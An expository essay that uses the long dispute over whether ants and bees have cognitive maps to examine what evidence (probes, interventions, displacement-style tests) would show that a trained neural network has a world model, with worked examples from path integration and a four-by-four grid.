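# What evidence licenses attributing a world model to a trained network

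## The insect map dispute and why it bears on trained networks

In artificial intelligence research, a world model is an internal state of a trained neural network that represents the state of whatever produced the network's input, and that the network uses to compute its output. For example, a network that reads a list of moves in a board game and names a legal next move has a world model if it keeps track of where the pieces are as it works out its answer. Researchers disagree about which networks have world models and about what evidence would show that they do.

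Since the 1980s, biologists have argued over a similar question about ants and bees, which travel long distances and find their way back. Some biologists credit them with an internal map, while others think simpler means are enough. This dispute is older than the one over trained networks, and its experiments are easier to picture. It also has a long record of evidence that looked decisive to one side but not to the other.

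### What a forager has to do

A foraging ant or bee searches for food along a path it cannot plan in advance, and then has to find its way back to its nest. The desert ant *Cataglyphis fortis* does this on North African salt pans with almost no landmarks. In Tunisia in 1969, the zoologist Rüdiger Wehner watched one of these ants meander until it found a dead fly, then run straight home over more than 100 metres to a nest hole he could barely see. Three explanations of this ability recur throughout the dispute.

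One is a *cognitive map*: a memory of several places in one common frame, which lets the animal set a course between any two of them. The frame is fixed to the terrain, not to the animal, so the nest and a feeding site keep the same positions in it wherever the animal is. An ant with a map gets home by working out where it is and finding the direction to the nest from there.

Another is *path integration*, which sailors call dead reckoning. The animal keeps a running estimate of its distance and direction from the starting point by summing its own movements. Desert ants take their headings from the sky, the earth's magnetic field and the wind, and they measure distance by counting steps and by the flow of the ground past their eyes. If step *i* has length *d*ᵢ and heading θᵢ, measured from east, the ant's position relative to the nest is

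P = Σ *d*ᵢ (cos θᵢ, sin θᵢ)

and the way back is −P, the *home vector*. An ant that has gone 40 metres east and 30 metres north has a home vector of 50 metres, pointing 37 degrees south of west. It needs no knowledge of anything on the ground in between. Biologists have established this thoroughly for walking ants. For insects on the wing the case is weaker: *Path integration and optic flow in flying insects* (2025), a review, found no conclusive evidence that they do it, although bees do take shortcuts across country they already know.

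The remaining explanation is *snapshot matching*, in which the animal steers to make its current view resemble a remembered one, without estimating its position. According to Webb's review *The internal maps of insects*, most current models follow one that Cartwright and Collett published in 1983. In these models the insect remembers the whole panorama as it fell on the eye, not a list of landmarks with their locations. If it keeps moving in whatever direction reduces the mismatch between the two views, it ends up where it took the snapshot.

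Biologists who reject the map think insects use both path integration and snapshot matching. So the dispute is over whether insects use a map or a set of simpler tools working together.

### From Tolman's rats to a stalemate over bees

In 1948, the American psychologist Edward Tolman proposed that rats learn mazes by building a cognitive map in the brain, "something like a field map of the environment". Many of his colleagues instead explained maze learning as a set of separate links between stimulus and response. Tolman based his proposal on the rats' behaviour. They remembered things that had never earned them a reward, seemed to compare options at a fork, searched unfamiliar mazes systematically, and could take a new route to a goal they had found before. That last ability, the *novel shortcut*, later became the standard test for a cognitive map. The idea won broad acceptance for mammals,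 helped by the discovery of cells in the rat brain whose firing tracks the animal's location, which earned John O'Keefe, May-Britt Moser and Edvard Moser a Nobel Prize in 2014.

The debate over insects went differently. In *The cognitive map debate in insects* (2023), the historian and philosopher of science Kelle Dhein follows two scientists, Wehner and Randolf Menzel. Both took their doctorates in Frankfurt in 1967 under Martin Lindauer, a student of Karl von Frisch, who had discovered the dance by which honeybees tell nestmates where food is. Wehner's thesis explained how bees recognise patterns by a template held in the coordinates of the eye. Menzel's showed that bees learn some colours faster than others, a difference that the eye could not account for and that pointed to a more central cause. When Menzel asked von Frisch where in the bee's brain the memory for flowers might lie, von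 Frisch answered, "Why in the brain? Isn't it much too small?"

Wehner started studying ants by accident. He and Menzel had gone to Israel in 1968 to experiment on bees, but the test site was next to a blossoming orange orchard, and the bees preferred the blossoms to the sugar water. Wehner noticed ants foraging alone nearby and began testing them instead.

In 1986 the American biologist James Gould reported that honeybees take novel shortcuts and concluded that they have a map of the kind Tolman described. Several groups objected, including Wehner and Menzel, who at the time both held that ants and bees have no such map (*Do insects have cognitive maps?*, 1990). They had run experiments like Gould's without getting his results, and argued that his results, even if correct, could be explained without a map.

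Menzel then changed his mind. From about 2000 he and his colleagues caught trained bees, released them elsewhere and tracked their flights home, and by 2014 he fully endorsed a map in honeybees. Wehner kept his position. In 2011 he and Holk Cruse published a computer model, later named Navinet, in which path integration and landmark memory are separate modules. Each module outputs a direction, and the model adds these directions together after weighting them. It never combines the modules' contents into a map, yet it reproduced flights that Menzel had recorded. Menzel accepted this result but not that it counted against the map, partly because the two camps disagree about what makes an explanation simple, and partly because the model's numbers came from walking ants rather than flying bees.

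The Santa Fe Institute's news summary of Dhein's work, *Study: Unravelling a debate on insect cognition* (2023), calls the outcome "a sort of stalemate" in which each side can explain the experimental results with its own model. The dispute continued in 2024. *Vector-based navigation in desert ants*, by Voegeli, Sommer and colleagues, including Wehner, still sees no need for a map in ants. *Landmark knowledge overrides optic flow in honeybee waggle dance distance estimation* favors a map in honeybees, but reports that its experiments could not distinguish a connected map of familiar places from a memory in which each place has its own homing vector.

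Dhein argues that the two sides mean the same thing by "map". Both also believe that insects have internal states that stand for something outside them, such as a home vector, which stands for a distance and a direction. They disagree about how the insect uses these states. In Wehner's phrase, insects know where to go, not where they are. Likewise, someone who denies that a trained network has a map can still accept that it has internal states that stand for something outside it.

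### What a trained network is

A neural network turns input numbers into output numbers through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. The result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, and the largest networks have many billions of them. *Training* sets them automatically. During training, a language model receives a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next word (strictly, the next token, which may be a piece of a word). The training procedure then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next word more probable, and repeats this process a vast number of times. In *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, Kenneth Li compares this to a game of guessing the next word.

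A network's *hidden state* is the set of numbers it computes between input and output. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token starts as a list of numbers, which successive layers revise using the lists for earlier tokens. Ordinary next-word training scores only the final prediction and does not specify what the intermediate numbers should represent, so a network that predicts well may have reached its predictions in more than one way.

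The standard small example is Othello-GPT, a network trained on sequences of moves from the board game Othello. Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* points out that the training data contained only these sequences, with no information about the eight-by-eight board, the colours or the players taking turns. After 20 million sequences, the network was nearly perfect at naming a legal next move. Did it work out the board, or something else that lets it name legal moves just as well?

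People who think the network models the board can draw on an idea from 1943, when the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism with a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head could try out alternatives there before acting, and so behave more safely and competently. When language models began to do things that nobody had explicitly trained them to do, such a model offered a ready explanation. The AI researcher Andrew Ng called the Othello work "a compelling demonstration that LLMs build world models" in a 2023 passage that *Beyond World Models* (2025) reprints.

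The opposing view is that prediction training yields a large collection of *heuristics*, local rules that give right answers in many cases without tracking the whole state of the world. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* took that side in September 2025, concluding that generative AI at the time appeared to learn "bags of heuristics" rather than world models. More recent work is harder to place in either camp. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, gave language models short descriptions of family trees, age orderings and similar structures, and found that models with more than about ten billion parameters could infer unstated relationships. These models internally represented the structure of the relationships separately from the names. But they stored the relationships mainly as links between pairs, which they combined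 when a question required it, rather than placing everything in one coordinate system. Whether this counts as a "map" depends on how the term is defined.

People are less clear about what they are disputing in the network debate than in the insect one. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) reports heated conversations in which it was unclear what people were arguing about, and offers a formal definition as a remedy.

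### Why the two questions have the same form

In both fields, the argument starts from success at a task, such as an ant getting home or a network outputting a legal move. More than one mechanism would produce that success, and the dispute is over whether an internal map or world model did.

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, makes the difficulty exact. Let M be the map or world model, R a *rival explanation* (a mechanism without a map or world model that would produce the same observations), and E the observation. Then

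P(M | E) / P(R | E) = [P(M) / P(R)] × [P(E | M) / P(E | R)]

The last factor compares how strongly the two explanations predict what happened. If they predict it equally well, the factor is 1 and the odds don't change, however impressive the performance. For example, an ant's straight run home is strong evidence against the idea that the ant wanders until it finds the nest by chance. But a map and a home vector predict the straight run equally well, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

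Li and colleagues give the corresponding case for machines. A program could predict every board position in tic-tac-toe by looking up the sequence of moves in a table, but few people would say that it has a model of the game. A lookup table can at least be detected, because it fails on sequences it does not contain. Heuristics are harder to distinguish from a model, since a good set of them also works on many sequences that the network never saw in training.

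Telling the explanations apart therefore requires situations where they predict different behaviour. An experimenter can pick up an ant at the feeder and set it down some distance to one side. If the ant has only its home vector, it will walk its old course and miss the nest by the distance it was moved, but if it has a map and recognises its new surroundings, it will correct for the move. Biologists call this a *displacement test*. The counterpart for a network is an input that its training data would not normally have led to.

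The bee dispute suggests that such tests may still not settle the question. A rival model as flexible as Navinet, which has several modules and adjustable weights between them, can often accommodate a result that its inventors did not foresee. An observation rules out a rival only if someone has stated the rival precisely enough for the observation to contradict it.

### Two advantages of studying a network

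A researcher who has a network's parameters can read every number in its hidden state, change any of them, and let the computation continue, which nobody can do with a bee. Menzel himself has argued that settling the insect dispute will require evidence from the cells and molecules of the brain, because behaviour reveals only the memories guiding the animal at the time.

Qin and colleagues used this access to test how models store family relationships. They had a model read that Alice has a daughter Beth, who has a daughter Carol, and separately that Daisy has a daughter Eve, who has a daughter Fiona. They then replaced the numbers the model had computed at the first "Beth" with those it had computed at "Eve" in the other story. If a model stores a relationship as a tag on the person, the swap should carry over the tag "has mother Daisy". If it stores the family structure separately from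 the names, Eve should take Beth's place and become Alice's daughter. The models answered as though Eve's mother were Alice. Ordinary questions could not have distinguished these two hypotheses, since both predict correct answers.

The numbers come without labels, so researchers still have to propose what they stand for and test the proposal. Only people who have the parameters get this kind of access. Qin and colleagues worked with eleven models whose parameters are public.

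The other advantage is that a researcher can choose a network's entire training history and then vary it. A shortcut is novel only if the animal has never travelled it, which is hard to guarantee with a wild insect. To rule out earlier travel, Voegeli and colleagues marked each ant with dots of paint, let it make exactly ten training runs through aluminium channels that hid the landscape, and took the channels down every evening so that no ant could explore them unobserved. Even so, each ant arrived with whatever it had learned earlier in life and whatever it had inherited. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained networks of one type, GPT-2, on routes through grids. A network that learned to predict the steps of random walks developed a map-like representation of the space, while networks trained to produce shortest paths came to depend on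 the explicit directions in their input. Because the researchers had controlled the networks' experience, they could attribute the difference to it.

This advantage is smaller with large commercial language models. A record of the training text exists, but it is far too long for anyone to read through, and companies seldom publish it. Outsiders therefore need an indirect way to test whether a model has inferred something or recalled it. Qin and colleagues replaced the names in their family trees with random three-letter strings. The larger models did as well as before, so they are unlikely to have been recalling particular families from their training text.

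## Stating exactly what a world-model claim asserts

The claim that a network has a world model can mean quite different things, and evidence for it in one sense may be irrelevant in another. In the essay *Renderers, Simulators, Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them* (2026), World Labs, a company that builds world models, complains that the term covers video generators with no grasp of physics, language models that make up games as they go, and accurate physics engines. The essay sorts these systems by output: renderers produce images, simulators produce a description of the state of the world, and planners produce actions. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, objects that this classifies the outputs without specifying what the internal model is.

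For a network trained only to predict, the dispute is about its internal model. A claim has to specify which part of the world the model represents, where in the network the model is, and how the network uses it. With language models, even "world" can be ambiguous. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) separates whether a language model understands human language from whether this gives it any understanding of what the language describes. He argues that the two questions need different kinds of evidence.

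### The definition of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg

Li and colleagues treat a network as a function *f* that turns an input *x* into an output *y*. Some part of the world, *W*, produces the input through a process of observation, α. In their example of a robot vacuum cleaner, *W* is a living room, α is the camera, *x* is the image and *y* is the set of motor commands. They then split the network somewhere in the middle. The first part, *f*₁, computes a hidden state *z* from *x*, and the second, *f*₂, computes *y* from *z*.

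The model *M* is a simplified description of the world, such as the robot's position on a floor plan. There are two ways to get to it. A function φ goes directly from the room to the position, as a person would by looking at the room and marking the plan. A function *g* goes from the network's hidden state to the position. The hidden state contains a world model if both give the same answer for every state *w* of the world:

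φ(*w*) = *g*(*f*₁(α(*w*)))

So far, any network would pass, because one could pick any *g*, call its output "the model", and define φ to match. Li and colleagues therefore require φ and *g* to come from classes of simple functions chosen in advance. The usual choice for *g* is a linear function, a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state. Most *probes*, which are simple functions trained to read some fact about the world from a hidden state, are linear. A complicated *g* might itself compute the robot's position from traces of the image left in the hidden state, and its success would then reveal little about the network. When nobody can describe the world mathematically, Li and colleagues accept as φ any description that a person can reasonably understand.

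Their real example is a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons was an excellent indicator of whether a review was positive or negative. Here *W* includes the reviewers and their feelings, *M* is the reviewer's sentiment, φ is a human labeller's judgement, and *g* reads off that neuron's value.

In practice the equation holds only approximately. Li and colleagues accept this, but add that an approximate match is evidence for a world model that explains only part of the network's behaviour. Heuristics may account for the rest.

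### Conditions that rule out trivial cases

A hidden state can satisfy this definition without the network having done anything interesting, so Li and colleagues add further conditions.

They call a world model *learned* if no equally simple function could read *M* directly from the input. (This is a technical use of the word, since a hand-written program can also meet the condition.) If the input already contains the model in readable form, finding it in the hidden state shows only that the network preserved it.

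A network's input can contain information about variables that were never recorded. Takens's theorem, a result about systems that change over time, gives an example. Suppose *n* numbers describe the state of a system and an observer records one number at each step. Under mild conditions, 2*n* + 1 successive readings are enough to reconstruct the whole state, up to a smooth change of coordinates. The state of a pendulum, for example, consists of its angle and its speed, so five successive readings of the angle are enough. A network trained to predict the next angle from five readings might therefore represent the speed without having discovered a hidden variable, because its input already amounted to a description of the full state.

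*Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (2026) reports recovering the state of affairs in short synthetic stories from a language model's hidden states with 98.1% accuracy. The same decoder reached 98.5% when it received only the input embeddings of each sentence, the numbers the model starts from before processing any context. The decoder was able to carry clues from one sentence to the next and apply a rule for updating the state, so it may have tracked the state itself. For similar reasons, *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeats four published decoding analyses using a fixed list of numbers for each word in place of a language model's hidden states.

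A world model is *emergent*, in Li and colleagues' sense, if no simple function could read *M* from the output. If someone trains a network to report the sentiment of a review, it is no surprise that sentiment can be found inside it, since the task required it. (Other researchers use "emergent" for abilities that appear suddenly during training, which is a separate matter.)

Neither condition guarantees that the network uses the model. The hidden state might have two parts, one containing the robot's position and the other containing everything that the motors depend on. A probe would find the position, but the position would have no effect on what the robot does. A world model is *causal* if the output depends on it. Li and colleagues distinguish two degrees:

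- **Complete:** *M* alone determines the output, so that *f*₂(*z*) = φ₂(*g*(*z*)) for some function φ₂. They think this is achievable for small networks trained on tasks such as clock arithmetic, but unlikely ever to be found in ChatGPT.
- **Partial:** *M* determines some aspect of the output, so that *h*(*f*₂(*z*)) = φ₂(*g*(*z*)), where *h* picks out that aspect. When Radford and colleagues fixed the sentiment neuron at zero, the network wrote negative reviews, and when they fixed it at one, it wrote positive reviews. The neuron controlled the tone without determining the next character.

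These equations can hold by coincidence on ordinary inputs. Suppose the hidden state contains two copies of the robot's position and the motors use only one of them. As long as the copies agree, both predict the robot's movements perfectly. To find out which one the motors use, a researcher has to change one copy and leave the other alone. This *intervention* creates a hidden state that no camera image would have produced, which is why Li and colleagues recommend testing the causal equation on hidden states outside the normal range.

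Language models sometimes encode information that they don't use. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) calls a representation "inert" if a probe can decode it but it plays no causal role in the response. Open-weight models struggled to use structures they had learned from a prompt, even when their hidden states encoded those structures.

A world model is *local* if the equations hold only for some states of the world. Li and colleagues cite a language model tuned on descriptions of actions in a narrow domain. Researchers found that it tracked the results of those actions, but had no evidence that it did anything similar with other text. Li and colleagues suspect that local models are the most anyone can hope to find in general-purpose systems. A claim about such a system should therefore specify the inputs it covers.

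Accuracy is not one of these conditions, so the tic-tac-toe lookup table can be perfectly accurate and still have no world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, by Vafa, Chen and colleagues, takes a behavioural approach instead. A network could do well by one standard and badly by the other.

### From tracking a state to planning with it

Li and colleagues deliberately define a world model without including how actions change the state. Under their definition, a chess network could have a world model by representing where the pieces are now, even if it could not work out where they would be after a move.

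Many researchers also require a world model to represent how states change. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by acting and receiving rewards, the term usually means a *transition model*, which takes a state *s* and an action *a* and gives the next state *s*′, or a probability *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) for each possible next state. The Shanghai team defines a world model as a compressed model of the physical world's state transitions. By that standard, a network that represents only the present state has no world model. Conversely, Li and colleagues note that some networks called "world models" need not contain one in their sense.

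Models of change also differ in which questions we can use them to answer. Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* illustrates this with a scale proposed by the MIT researcher Jacob Andreas. A map of the solar system shows which planet is closest to the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, also shows the planets' relative positions at later points in their orbits. Predicting how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five percent heavier requires a simulator that includes gravity.

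A still more demanding claim is that the system uses its model to plan, as Craik proposed, by comparing the predicted results of actions before choosing one. Quanta Magazine also uses "world model" in this sense. A network might be able to predict the result of an action and still choose its actions by habit.

For the robot vacuum cleaner, the claims run from weaker to stronger as follows:

1. A simple function reads the robot's position from its hidden state.
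2. No equally simple function reads the position from the camera image or the motor commands.
3. Changing the position in the hidden state changes the motor commands in the way the new position would require.
4. The network can compute the position that would follow from a given movement.
5. The network compares such predicted positions when it chooses a movement.

Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the claims below it. A probe, for example, supports the first but provides no evidence about the third. A later claim can also hold without an earlier one, since a network could use a position that was already easy to read from its input. The everyday sense of "world model" combines the first and third claims.

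### What a map requires

Navigation researchers set a different requirement. In *Unpacking the navigation toolbox*, Jeffery, Cheng and colleagues (2024) say that a cognitive map, loosely speaking, gives each location a unique place in a coordinate system, so that the animal can in principle represent any location in the space. They put a single vector at the same general level of complexity as a map because it combines distance with direction, but they do not call it a map. They place matching a skyline to a remembered one a level lower because it gives a direction of travel but no distance. In *No Need for a Cognitive Map*, Cruse and Wehner (2011) describe the map they reject by the novel shortcuts it would allow.

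Lochner, Honerkamp and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning as a Robotics-Inspired Framework for Insect Navigation*, arrange kinds of map by how much geometry they preserve. A fine grid records what is at every point. A vector map keeps only the positions of important places. A topological graph may record only which places can be reached from which others. All of these relate places to one another and to the navigator. A remembered view does not, though it can still guide an animal to one place. Wehner's phrase about insects that know where to go, not where they are, describes animals that navigate by such views.

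A cognitive map is therefore a stronger requirement than a world model in Li and colleagues' sense. A desert ant that steers by its home vector has a world model in that sense, but one vector to one place is not a cognitive map. Someone who finds a usable position in a network's hidden state has shown about as much as biologists have for the ant. To show that the network has a map, they would also need evidence that it stores several places and can set a course between any two of them.

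### Three programs for a four-by-four grid

A small example shows how a program can meet one of these standards without meeting another. A counter starts in the south-west corner of a board with four columns and four rows. It moves one square at a time to the north, east, south or west, and a move against the edge leaves it where it is. A program receives a list of moves and must output the directions that are open from the counter's final square. *W* is the board with its counter, *x* is the list of moves, *y* is the set of open directions, and *M* is the counter's square, given as a column and a row numbered from 0 to 3.

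The first program is a lookup table that stores the right answer for every list of ten moves, which takes 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 rows, in no particular order. The second keeps track of its column and row. Each move changes one of them by 1, unless that would take it below 0 or above 3. The program counts east as open if the column is less than 3, and it has similar rules for the other directions. The third stores a graph of sixteen places with arbitrary names, listing where each of the four moves leads from each place. It follows the moves through the graph and reports a direction as open if it leads to a different place. It also has a search routine that finds the shortest route from its current place to any other.

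| Does the program meet the condition? | Lookup table | Running coordinates | Stored graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simple function of the hidden state gives the square | No | Yes | Yes, using a key with 16 entries |
| Learned: the square is not as easy to read from the input | – | Yes | Yes |
| Emergent: the square is not readable from the output | – | Yes | Yes |
| Causal: the output depends on the stored square | – | Yes, completely | Yes, completely |
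| Holds for lists of any length | – | Yes | Yes |
| Computes the next square from a square and a move | No | Yes | Yes |
| Uses such predictions to plan | No | No | Yes |
| Holds several places and sets courses between any two | No | No | Yes |

The lookup table fails at the start because its hidden state is the number of the matching row, and only a second table with over a million entries can turn that number into the square. A weighted sum with a separate weight for every row would also work, but it is the same table in another form. The class of simple functions therefore needs a limit on size as well as shape. Freeborn treats understanding as a matter of degree and places pure memorisation at zero because it does not compress the regularities it is meant to capture.

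The coordinates meet the learned condition only because the board has edges. With two moves, east-east ends in column 2, west-west in column 0, east-west in column 0 and west-east in column 1. If the column were a weighted sum of the moves, even with different weights for the first and second move, the first two columns would add up to the same total as the last two. The totals are 2 and 1, so no linear function of the input gives the column. On a board without edges, the column would be the number of moves east minus the number of moves west, and the program would fail the condition even though it kept the same kind of coordinates. An ant's home vector also fails if the input is already a list of steps with their directions, because the vector is just their sum. An internal state that fails the learned condition may still be present and useful, but finding it is weak evidence that the system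 had to do any substantial computation to produce it.

The emergent condition holds because the counter can move in all four directions from any of the four middle squares, so the answer doesn't determine which of them it is on. The causal condition holds because changing the stored column from 3 to 2 adds east to the answer, as it should.

The coordinates program has a rule for computing the next square, but it applies the rule only to moves it has received. It could return to its starting corner, as an ant does with a home vector, but it has no memory of other places. If it had a list of their coordinates, it could calculate courses between them, though biologists disagree about whether such a set of vectors from a common origin already counts as a map.

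All three programs give the same answers on ten-move lists. The lookup table fails when the list has eleven moves, but the coordinate and graph programs give the same answers on lists of any length. To tell those two apart, an experimenter would have to ask for a route between two places or inspect how the programs work inside.

### Does anything read the map?

Some researchers object to explaining behaviour by internal maps at all. Guest and Martin's *Are Neurocognitive Representations ‘Small Cakes’?* takes its title from the philosopher Fred Dretske's remark that a recipe for cake can't list a cake as an ingredient. If a rat finds its way by using a map in its brain, something in the brain must read the map. If that reader is as clever as a person with a street plan, the explanation assumes the ability it was supposed to explain.

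Guest and Martin also argue that correlation is not enough to establish representation. The temperature and moisture of a brick in an outside wall correlate with the weather, but few people would say that the brick represents the weather. When scientists find patterns in the brain that match the layout of a maze, they may be the only ones using those patterns as a map. The psychologist James Gibson had made a similar point when he asked what "internal perceiver" looked at the map.

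This is a good objection to claims that rest on a probe alone. The researcher adds the probe as an outside reader, so its success doesn't show that the network contains a reader of its own. But the causal condition answers the objection in principle, because it requires the rest of the network to use the state. In the coordinates program, the reader is the rule that checks whether the column is less than 3. That rule needs no knowledge of maps, so we don't have to assume a further reader. The brick fails the causal condition because nothing in it uses its moisture to do anything suited to the weather.

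*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes the same two requirements in philosophical terms. An internal state must reliably carry information about some feature, and the system must use that information. A language model choosing between "is" and "are" meets both requirements if a probe can decode from its hidden state whether the subject is singular or plural, and if removing that information makes the model choose the wrong verb.

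They add that a genuine representation must also be able to be wrong. Probes and interventions alone can't establish this, because they don't settle what a state is *supposed* to represent. Many philosophers look for the answer in a history of selection, which for a network would be its training. Given such an account, errors can be evidence of misrepresentation. Suppose the model chooses a plural verb for a singular subject, and the probe shows that its hidden state encodes "plural". If changing the state to "singular" corrects the verb, the model probably misrepresented the subject. This case is harder to make for facts about the world than for grammar, because next-word prediction rewards a network for getting the text right, whatever the text is about. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière have argued that later training on human preferences can give internal states the function of tracking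 the world, but their argument depends on a contested theory of representation.

The causal condition also meets only part of Guest and Martin's demand for a mechanism. An intervention may show that a state affects the output without showing how the later layers turn that state into an answer. A few lines are enough to explain the grid programs completely, but all we have for the sentiment neuron is evidence that it affects tone.

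Van Woerkum (2023), in *Animal navigation without mental representation*, raises a different challenge by arguing that an animal may not need an internal map because its surroundings provide enough structure. Albatrosses cross apparently featureless ocean partly by smell. Underwater mountains push nutrients to the surface, where plankton flourish, and when other plankton graze on them, a compound is released that makes the air smell stronger. Van Woerkum suggests that a bird could learn the sequence of rising, falling and steady scents that leads to a distant feeding ground without representing where the feeding ground is. No definition can rule out this rival explanation, so it has to be tested against the behaviour of the animal in question.

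## Ruling out path integration and stored vectors

Path integration makes the most exact predictions of the alternatives to the hypothesis that insects have a map. This makes it the easiest to rule out if an insect can only keep a running total of its movements. But an insect that also remembers earlier totals can do much of what people once took as proof of a map.

### From steps to a home vector

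An ant can keep its home vector H up to date one step at a time. A step of length *d* with heading θ changes it as follows:

H(new) = H(old) − *d* (cos θ, sin θ)

The ant has to remember only the current value of H, not the path, so a long, winding trip takes no more memory than a short, straight one.

Suppose an ant walks 30 metres east from its nest and then 40 metres north, where it finds food. Its home vector is now (−30, −40), or 50 metres on a course 37 degrees west of south. An experimenter puts the ant in a closed container and carries it 20 metres east. The ant has taken no steps and seen no ground go by, so its home vector stays the same. On release at (50, 40), it follows that vector and stops at (20, 0), 20 metres east of the nest. An ant that had a map and recognised the release site would instead run 64 metres home, on a course 51 degrees west of south.

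Real desert ants behave like the first ant, according to *Path integration and optic flow in flying insects*. After being displaced, they run in the original direction and start to search at about the distance where the nest should be.

The ants would need to search even if nobody had moved them, because every estimate of heading and distance is slightly off. *A Vector-Based Computational Model of Multimodal Insect Learning Walks* simulates this by adding a small random error to each movement. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the typical error in the total grows with the square root of the number of steps. An ant can't detect this error from the total alone, so it searches in widening loops around the point where its home vector reached zero. It keeps integrating as it searches, which lets it return to the centre.

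A desert ant's running total resets to zero only when the ant enters the nest. Voegeli and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers carried ants from a feeder to the nest entrance. Despite the smell of the nest, the landmarks around it and nestmates going in and out, the ants ran off in the direction that would have taken them from the feeder to the nest. Familiar surroundings evidently don't correct the running total, though the ant may still use them in other ways.

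Biologists have a fairly good idea of where in the insect brain these computations happen. The central complex, a region in the middle of the brain, contains neurons that work as a compass. *A framework for constructing insect steering circuits* describes the activity across these neurons as a wave with a single peak, whose position tracks the direction of the insect's head. Other neurons there represent the direction the insect is trying to go. *Scanning and active sampling behaviours emerge from conserved insect neural circuits* explains that the circuit compares the two directions and signals a turn to the left or right.

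The wave shape is convenient for path integration because it can represent a distance as well as a direction. Suppose each neuron has a preferred direction φ and its activity is *L* cos(φ − θ). The whole pattern then represents a vector of length *L* pointing in direction θ. Adding two such patterns, neuron by neuron, produces the pattern for the sum of the two vectors, so a brain can add vectors with a very simple mechanism. That makes both path integration and more elaborate uses of vectors plausible, and only experiments on behaviour can establish how insects use vectors.

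### Adding memory

Desert ants can return to a good feeding site, even days later and across ground without landmarks. A running total alone would get them home but not back to the food. Voegeli and colleagues explain the return with a *food vector*. When the ant finds food, it stores its home vector in long-term memory. On a later trip, it recalls this vector with the sign reversed and walks until its running total matches.

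An ant's food vector and home vector seem to be a single memory. In open-jaw experiments, biologists let ants walk to a feeder but released them for the return trip at a different spot nearby. Even after dozens of repetitions, the ants did not learn the direct way home from the release site. They rotated their home vector only part of the way toward it, and on their next trip out they rotated their food vector by the same amount, although the feeder hadn't moved. An ant that remembered the feeder and the release site as two places on a map would have had no reason to rotate its food vector.

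Ants also attach vectors to landmarks. When an ant recognises a bush on its way home, it may set off in a compass direction it has learned to take from there. Biologists call this a *local vector*, and on familiar routes it tends to override the home vector. *Aggressive conflict used as landmark information in homing desert ants* suggests that even the site of a fight with foreign ants can serve as such a landmark.

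Cruse and Wehner built a simulated network, Navinet, to test how well an insect could navigate using these memories and no map. It contains a running total, a stored food vector for each of two feeding sites, and a set of landmark memories, each of which gives a compass direction when the simulated ant is near that landmark. A group of "motivation units" controls which memories can take effect. The units come in pairs, such as outbound and inbound or site A and site B, and each unit suppresses the other in its pair. A landmark learned on the way home from A therefore has no effect when the ant is heading out to B.

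The network's course is a weighted average of the directions from its active memories, but the memories inhibit one another so strongly that one nearly always determines the course alone. For example, a recognised landmark switches off the path integrator completely. The main exception is when an ant has run the full length of its home vector without finding the nest. Random turns then mix with the integrator's pull back towards the starting point, and the ant searches in loops without being programmed to.

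None of the stored memories has access to the contents of another. The only subtraction that the network can perform is between the running total C and whichever food vector is active. This is still enough for a novel shortcut. Suppose the simulated ant walks to site A and finds no food there. The motivation unit for A weakens, the unit for B takes over, and the ant follows the difference between its food vector for B and its running total:

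B − C = B − A

The two sides are equal because walking to A made the ant's running total equal to A. The ant heads straight for B along a line it has never travelled, without needing to recall the vector to A or compare two stored places.

The network reproduced most of the flights of Menzel's displaced honeybees without extra assumptions, but some of these bees had flown to the feeder first and then to the hive. To reproduce those flights, Cruse and Wehner had to assume that the outbound and inbound units were both active and alternated. They acknowledge that they can't explain why the outbound unit would be active in these bees.

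### A shortcut with only the sky in view

Voegeli and colleagues tested the shortcut in real ants in Tunisia in 2005, before the simulation, but the full report did not appear until 2024. Wehner worked on both the experiment and the simulation, so the simulated shortcut was not a blind prediction.

Two training channels led away from the nest, 45 degrees apart. Feeder A was 4.5 metres along one channel, and feeder B was 5.7 metres along the other. B was to the left of A for some ants and to the right for others. The channels were seven centimetres wide, with plain grey walls, and an ant inside could see only a strip of sky. The feeders were below the floor, out of sight. Each ant made four runs to A, four to B and then two more to A.

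For the test, the researchers removed the feeders and opened a third channel, which crossed the end of the first at right angles. An ant that found no food at A soon entered this channel and ran back and forth in it, and the researchers recorded its first ten turning points.

The ants' two food vectors are enough to work out where they should have gone. With the first channel as the vertical axis and B on the right, in metres:

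A = (0, 4.5)

B = 5.7 × (sin 45°, cos 45°) = (4.03, 4.03)

B − A = (4.03, −0.47)

The shortcut is therefore 4.1 metres long and runs at 97 degrees to the first channel, nearly in line with the test channel.

Of the 60 ants that knew both feeders, 40 went towards B before making their first turn. If each ant had picked a side at random, 40 or more would have gone towards B less than one time in a hundred. Among 17 control ants that had visited only feeder A, eight went left first and nine went right. A third of the trained ants started in the wrong direction, so the first turn shows only a tendency. Their later turns fit the same pattern, as they searched first around A and then further and further towards B, while the control ants searched evenly on both sides.

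The researchers also exploited a flaw in their apparatus. An ant that sees only a strip of sky misreads the pattern of polarised light, and the size of the error depends on the channel's direction and the time of day. The team used earlier measurements of these errors to estimate where each ant would have believed feeder B to be. With B on the left, for example, an ant tested at about 12:15 should have placed it 2.3 metres from A, and one tested two hours later, 5.6 metres. The ants' searches peaked nearer to these mistaken positions than to the true one.

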